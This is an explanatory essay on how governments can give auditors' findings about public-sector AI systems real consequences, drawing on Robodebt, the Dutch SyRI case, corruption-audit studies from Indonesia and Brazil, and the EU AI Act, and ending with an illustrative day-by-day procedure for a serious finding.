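Deanna Amato's lawsuit forced the Australian government to either defend Robodebt's income averaging in court or concede. An auditor's finding rarely forces such a choice. Officials can usually answer it vaguely, or not at all, and keep the system running. Governments could make this harder by setting a deadline for the reply, questioning officials in public, letting a system's authorization expire, withholding funding, having the auditor check the fix, or letting affected people use the finding in court.

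### A deadline for the reply

Under the US Code, as published on the government's GovInfo site, an agency head who receives a recommendation from the Government Accountability Office (GAO) has 180 days to send GAO and the relevant committees of Congress a written statement of the action "taken or planned". The agency must also send the statement to the committees that control spending, with its next budget request. Others can point to a missed deadline as a breach of the law, and a written reply lets the next auditor compare what the agency said with what it did.

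This duty used to be stricter. Justia's *2015 US Code* (2015) gives agencies only 60 days to report the action they have taken. An agency can now wait until the last day and comply by reporting what it plans to do, and the law sets no penalty for missing the deadline.

An agency can also decline to comment on a report before GAO publishes it. In March 2026 GAO recommended that OMB add examples of known privacy risks to its AI guidance and give agencies more help with questions such as how to audit a model that contains sensitive information. OMB received a draft but provided no comments. The law allows this, because it requires GAO to print an agency's comments only if the agency submits some. OMB had until 22 September 2026 to respond formally to the two recommendations, and a promise to consider them would have been enough.

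Britain relies on convention instead. The government normally answers a Public Accounts Committee report within two months, accepting or rejecting each recommendation and giving a target date for those it accepts. This convention is faster and more specific than the American duty. But DWP could still accept a recommendation on its payment errors and mark it as implemented by citing reports it had already published.

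It's hard to tell how much a deadline achieves by itself, because every agency that GAO audits has the same one. A stricter duty would at least make vague replies easier to spot, by requiring the agency to state its decision on each recommendation, its reasons, the official responsible, the completion date and the evidence that would prove the work was done.

### Hearings

At a hearing, legislators can ask a follow-up question when an answer is vague. Repeated hearings probably work better than single ones, because an official who makes a promise at one can expect to be asked about it at the next. Since 2015, the US House oversight committee has used a scorecard, based partly on GAO data, to grade large agencies on how they manage information technology, and has questioned officials about their grades. The committee could add a grade for AI based, for example, on the share of high-impact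 systems with a completed impact assessment.

The weakness is that legislators choose which audits to pursue. Ontario's public accounts committee selected three other audits for review but not the one on AI. A committee controlled by the governing party may also be reluctant to embarrass that party's ministers, which is one reason an opposition member chairs Britain's Public Accounts Committee. Agencies may try to improve their grade without improving the system, for instance by completing assessments that nobody uses.

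### Permission that runs out

A system can keep running after a government replies to an audit or attends a hearing, but if its authorisation expires, it has to stop until somebody renews it. Most cars in Britain need a yearly safety test once they are three years old, and drivers generally can't legally use a car whose certificate has lapsed, even if no police officer notices. Similarly, a prosecutor must approve each profile in the Dutch police's iTrechter, and no profile may run for more than a year. A government could authorise a benefits model for 12 months and refuse renewal while a serious finding remained open.

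In *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, a report to the body that advises US agencies on their procedures, Karanicolas (2024) recommends that agencies plan for AI systems failing so that they are willing to retire them. He considers FedRAMP, the federal programme that authorises cloud services for government use, the most comprehensive model for overseeing AI across agencies. But he doubts it could handle the variety of ways agencies use AI to enforce the law.

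An AI system can keep running after its permission expires. The US Department of Agriculture ran 73 AI systems without the security authorisation that its own rules required. Whoever grants the permission therefore needs some practical control, such as the power to cut the system's access to the agency's data. Renewal can also become routine. An official with 200 renewals to sign in the last week of December won't read many of the files, and an agency with no fallback can always argue that stopping the system would be worse.

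### Holding back money

An Indonesian programme for village projects shows how conditional funding can fail. It paid for roads and other small works in about 15,000 villages a year and released the money in instalments of 40%, 40% and 20%. Before the second and third instalments, the project team had to explain its spending at an open village meeting and get the meeting's approval. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) estimates that about a quarter of the money for roads still went missing. A typical village had 2,500 adults, but only 30 to 50 came to the meetings, and most of them belonged to the village elite. The condition was sound, but the people who judged whether a team had met it were often close to the team.

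A finance ministry could withhold the next payment to the AI vendor, or part of the agency's management budget, until the agency answers the audit. It shouldn't withhold benefits, because claimants would then suffer for the agency's delay. The US Congress has occasionally frozen part of the Pentagon's travel budget until the department handed over documents. The *Good Accounting Obligation in Government Act* (2019) also requires agencies to list their outstanding audit recommendations in the document that justifies their yearly budget request. Congress can therefore see the recommendations alongside the request, although it doesn't have to act on them.

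A legislature may have no separate AI budget to withhold. Fewer than half of the twelve countries in EUROSAI's parallel audit reported a clearly defined one. Others included AI spending in wider digital programmes, where a legislature can't easily cut funding for one model without also cutting it for other things, such as a website.

### Checking the repair

GAO already confirms for itself that an agency has done what it recommended, because it has a right to the agency's records. Under the law on GovInfo, if an agency doesn't supply a record within a reasonable time, GAO can send the agency's head a written request. The head then has 20 days to describe what the agency is withholding and why.

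For an AI system, the auditor should repeat the measurement that produced the finding. If the finding was that a model flagged too many older claimants, a new policy on age bias doesn't show that the number has fallen. The auditor should also measure the other groups again, because a retrained model can flag too many people under 25 instead of too many over 45. Repeat measurement was part of the package that made pollution audits in Gujarat more honest. The main drawback is that every recheck takes staff away from new audits.

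### Courts and appeals

A court can issue an order that the government must obey, and a person who has suffered a loss has a motive to seek one. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI, the Dutch welfare-fraud system, violated the right to private life. The government stopped using SyRI, although it had never let outsiders examine the model.

As Robodebt shows, an agency can avoid such a ruling by settling each case before it sets a precedent. This tactic would be less useful if the agency had to tell everyone whose decision an audit finding may affect, and if the appeal body treated the finding as evidence that the decision was wrong unless the agency proved otherwise. The second change would shift the burden of proof from a claimant, who can't see the model, to the agency that runs it. It would also lead to some undeserved payments, since a model that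 is unfair on average still makes many correct decisions.

### The village roads experiment

The best evidence that audits with consequences change public bodies comes from studies of corruption. Olken studied 608 villages in Java that were about to surface a dirt road. Before construction, his field staff told a randomly chosen group that the government's audit agency would definitely audit their project and present the results at a village meeting. For the rest, the chance of an audit stayed at about 4%.

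To measure theft independently, Olken sent engineers to dig ten small holes in each finished road and estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Other staff found out local prices and wages. The "missing" share was roughly the gap between what the village reported spending and what the road appeared to have cost.

That share was 27.7% in the villages without the guaranteed audit and 19.2% in the villages with it. The estimate isn't very precise. The reduction for roads alone falls from 8.5 percentage points to 4.8 in one of Olken's statistical models, but when he includes related works such as culverts, it is about nine points in every model.

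The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than the auditors' corrections. The missing share fell by about as much in villages audited only after the engineers had taken their measurements as in villages that an auditor visited during construction. J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia* reports that many people considered the audit agency itself corrupt. Prosecutions were rare, but a village head could lose an election. Olken estimates that a guaranteed audit cut the missing share to about 6% where the head faced an election within two years.

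Even when an audit was certain, almost a fifth of the money was unaccounted for. The auditors reported problems in 90% of villages, but most were breaches of procedure, such as missing receipts, which would not have proved theft in court. In the audited villages, project officials also gave more of the jobs to their relatives. The auditors didn't check who had been hired, so officials may have replaced one way of profiting with another.

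### Brazil's audit lotteries

In 2003 Brazil's federal comptroller began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they spent federal money. Ten to fifteen auditors visited each one for a week or two. The comptroller published their report and sent it to prosecutors, the federal police and the local judiciary, among others.

*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) uses these lotteries to test whether an audit changes later behaviour. Some municipalities were drawn more than once. Within each state, chance alone determined which municipalities in a given draw had been audited before, so the paper could compare them fairly with those that had not. Auditors found about 8% fewer acts of corruption in the previously audited municipalities.

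A past audit also made later legal action (a police crackdown or a mayor's conviction for misconduct) about 20% more likely. Avis and colleagues found that this effect was concentrated in municipalities with their own court district. News of audits also spread between municipalities. Each additional audited neighbour reduced corruption by 7.5% in municipalities with a local AM radio station, but had no such effect where local media were absent.

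Mayors in their second term, who can't run again immediately, responded about as strongly as those in their first, so fear of voters doesn't seem to be the main explanation. Using a model of how mayors weigh these risks, Avis and colleagues attribute 72% of the reduction to the expected legal consequences of corruption. Unlike the 8%, that percentage depends on the model's assumptions. Elections seem to have mattered more in Indonesia. Officials in both studies responded to consequences, but the studies differ on which consequence works best.

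### What carries over to AI audits

Expecting an audit can deter an official from stealing, but it won't help her find a fault she may not know about, such as a model that wrongly flags older people. Most AI findings therefore resemble what Brazil's auditors called mismanagement, such as badly completed documents or improperly stored food and medical equipment. Avis and colleagues found that audits had no clear effect on mismanagement. They estimated a 2.3% reduction, with a margin of error that runs from a fall of about 10% to a rise of about 6%. Audits may have reduced mismanagement somewhat, but the study isn't good evidence that they did.

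Some failures with government AI are closer to corruption because they are deliberate. An official might label a system low risk to avoid the safeguards, sign an assessment that nobody carried out, or leave a known fault alone to keep the savings. Consequences could deter these choices, but the officials responsible seldom risk anything like the five-year ban from office that a convicted Brazilian mayor faces.

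Olken's result on timing may be the most useful for AI, because officials who expect an audit can change their behavior before the auditor arrives. A government could therefore announce, before an agency signs the contract, that an auditor will measure the system's errors and publish them. A national auditor who examines 10 of 200 AI systems a year gives each a 5% chance of an audit, close to the 4% chance in Olken's study under which over a quarter of the road money disappeared. Guaranteed audits of the 20 riskiest systems might achieve more, but agencies would then have a stronger reason to keep their systems off that list.

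The rise in jobs for relatives suggests that predictable audit criteria are risky. If auditors always test for disparities by age and sex, an agency may fix those and neglect people with disabilities.

### What the EU AI Act adds

Besides logging, the AI Act requires most public bodies that use a high-risk system to assess its impact on fundamental rights before they first use it (Article 27). They must describe how and for how long they will use the system, whom it could harm, who will oversee it, and what they will do if harm occurs. They must then notify the national regulator of the results, but they don't need its approval.

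*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July, lets agencies reuse parts of their data protection assessment. It also requires the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, to supply a template questionnaire, including through an automated tool. These changes will save work where the two assessments overlap, but they will also make it easier to complete the form without thinking about the system.

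Public authorities must also register their use of most high-risk systems in an EU database, and may not use a system that its provider hasn't registered. Police and migration authorities register in a section that the public can't see.

The Act relies heavily on self-assessment. A provider of a system for one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as deciding who gets welfare benefits, generally certifies its own compliance. Among those uses, only biometric systems may need an outside assessor. A provider can also decide that its system isn't high-risk because it poses no significant risk. It must document that decision and register the system, though the amendment has reduced the information it has to enter. It has to share its reasoning with the regulator only if the regulator asks. American agencies can similarly give a system a lower risk label.

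When equality bodies and other rights authorities request documents, the regulator must now answer "without undue delay". If the documents aren't enough to show whether a system has broken the law, these authorities can ask the regulator to organise a technical test. The regulator can require a correction or take a system off the market, but the Act doesn't let these authorities order changes themselves.

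The AI Office can set a correction deadline for companies it directly supervises, then charge them up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. It can't do this to an agency that only uses another provider's system, because national regulators supervise such users. Each country also decides how far its regulator can fine public bodies. Fines may be the wrong penalty for public bodies anyway, since taxpayers would pay them and the system could keep running.

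Few of these duties have much practical effect yet. The Act's bans have applied since February 2025, including those on certain kinds of social scoring and on predicting from profiling alone that someone will commit a crime. Public bodies must also take measures to help their staff understand AI. The rules that define high-risk systems, and the duty to assess those systems' impact on rights, start in December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. The provisions on registration and rights authorities were not postponed, but they have little to apply to until those rules start.

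Even then, the Act won't oblige an agency to answer its national auditor. An auditor who finds a serious fault could report it to the regulator, which may have the power to act. EUROSAI recommends that governments strengthen enforceable mechanisms, such as defined accountability and checks before deployment, because ethical commitments often remain principles that nobody can test.

### Who can dismiss the auditor?

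A government has more reason to want a friendly auditor when an audit can have greater consequences for it. US law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed, case-specific reasons before removing an inspector general. President Trump gave neither when he dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025. Eight of them sued, including those for the Department of Agriculture and the Small Business Administration.

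In September 2025 Ana Reyes, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that the dismissals had broken the law, but she refused to reinstate the eight inspectors general. She reasoned that the president could send the notice and dismiss them again 30 days later. As she applied it, the law requires a president to explain a dismissal but doesn't prevent it.

In 2026, after the dismissals, the inspectors general's offices at Agriculture and the SBA both criticised how their agencies managed AI. The dismissals may still have made successors more cautious about starting audits, but nobody can count the audits that were never started.

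National auditors have stronger protection. The head of GAO serves one 15-year term and the head of Britain's National Audit Office serves one ten-year term, so neither needs to please anyone to be reappointed. Only Congress can remove the head of GAO, and only for reasons set out in law. The head of the National Audit Office can be removed early only if both Houses of Parliament ask for it.

Control over an auditor's budget is another way to put pressure on it. In Britain, a commission of MPs, not the Treasury, examines the National Audit Office's budget. GAO depends on Congress, where a House committee proposed in 2025 to cut its funding by about half. The cut didn't become law, but the proposal shows that an auditor protected from the president can still be vulnerable to legislators. Fixing the budget for several years would help, as would barring the legislature from cutting it during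 an audit.

### Objections

*Audits with consequences are slow and expensive.* They can be, and an agency that has to answer 60 findings will write 60 short answers. That is a reason to reserve the strongest measures for a few serious findings. The harder worry is that an auditor might be wrong and stop a system that works. Suppose the auditor is right with probability $r$, running a faulty system does net harm $H$ a week, and stopping a sound one costs $C$ a week. Stopping is the better default if

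$$r \times H > (1 - r) \times C$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that $H$ is £50,000 and $C$ is £150,000. If serious findings are right 80% of the time, stopping the system avoids an expected £40,000 of harm at an expected cost of £30,000, so it is worthwhile even though a mistaken stop costs three times as much as a missed fault. At 70%, the figures are £35,000 and £45,000, so the system should keep running while somebody checks the finding. Auditors who want the power to stop a system therefore need to know how often their findings are right.

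*Agencies already have too many reviewers.* An internal board, a data protection authority, an equality body, a national auditor and a legislative committee may all review the same benefits model, and each may assume that another is following up. Some evidence supports this worry. Olken also tried to increase villagers' own monitoring by handing out hundreds of invitations to the meetings and, in some villages, anonymous comment forms. On average this made little difference. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed the experiment and found a large effect in villages without a guaranteed audit but none in villages with one. They argue that a credible audit can discourage people from monitoring for themselves. This is a later subgroup analysis, so it deserves less confidence than the main result. Still, it suggests making one named reviewer responsible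 for each finding, with the others free to add evidence.

If a finding can stop a system or end a career, officials have a reason to keep fewer records and dispute every word of an audit. Avis and colleagues considered whether Brazilian mayors had merely learned to hide corruption better, and found no evidence that they had. But bias is probably easier to hide than a fake supplier, because an agency can avoid collecting the data that would reveal it. One remedy is to penalise concealment and missed deadlines, but not the fault itself. An agency that reported a fault in its own model could get more time to repair it than one that waited for an auditor to find it.

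Bans, courts and journalists sometimes work better than audits. A ban doesn't require anyone to judge whether a particular model is accurate enough, and it suits uses that would be wrong even if the model worked perfectly. It suits a fraud model less well, because the same model may be fair with one cut-off and unfair with another. Lawsuits did more than auditors to end Robodebt, and journalists did more than auditors to end the student-grant profile. But lawsuits and journalism both depend on somebody noticing the problem, and the people a model harms often don't know it exists.

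In Brazil, audits seem to have worked partly through courts and local radio. Their legal effects were concentrated where there were courts, and their effects on neighbours were concentrated where there was local radio. Audits would probably achieve less in a country with weak courts and no local press.

### A serious finding, day by day

The proposed procedure below combines these arrangements, and its deadlines are illustrative. In this example, a national auditor finds that a benefits agency's fraud model pauses payments to people over 45 twice as often as to others, although its flags are correct no more often for that group. The finding counts as serious under criteria the legislature set in advance, because the model delays money that people live on. An AI regulator outside the agency decides whether the model may run.

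| By day | Who acts | What they do | If they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | National auditor | Sends the finding, the data and the test to the agency head, the regulator and the legislature's audit committee | The procedure doesn't start |
| 2 | The model's named owner in the agency | Preserves the logs and the model version, and checks that staff can work without the model | The regulator secures a copy of the logs |
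| 10 | Agency head | Publishes a decision to stop, restrict or keep the model, with reasons | The regulator cuts the model's access to the payments system on day 11 |
| 30 | Regulator | Confirms or overrules any decision to keep the model running | The model stops |
| 45 | Agency head | Publishes a repair plan with a named official, a completion date and a list of decisions to reopen | The committee questions the agency head in public by day 60 |
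| 120 | Official named in the plan | Delivers the repaired model | The permission lapses, and the agency has to apply again as if for a new system |
| 150 | National auditor | Repeats the test on new cases and publishes the result | The model stays off, and the committee questions the auditor |
| 180 | Agency head | Finishes reopening the affected decisions and writes to each person | Anyone on the list who appeals wins, unless the agency proves that the decision was right |

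Even if the model is off, the auditor can test it on day 150 by having it score new requests without pausing any of them. The committee may extend one deadline once, by 30 days, after publishing its reasons. The agency can reject the finding on day 10, but it must then persuade the regulator within 20 days.

The entry for day 11 suits a fraud model, which the agency can do without for a while, but not software that calculates everybody's monthly payment. For that software, the default could be to pay each person at least last month's amount until the agency's head decides. Some people would get too much, and the cost to the agency would grow each month without a decision.
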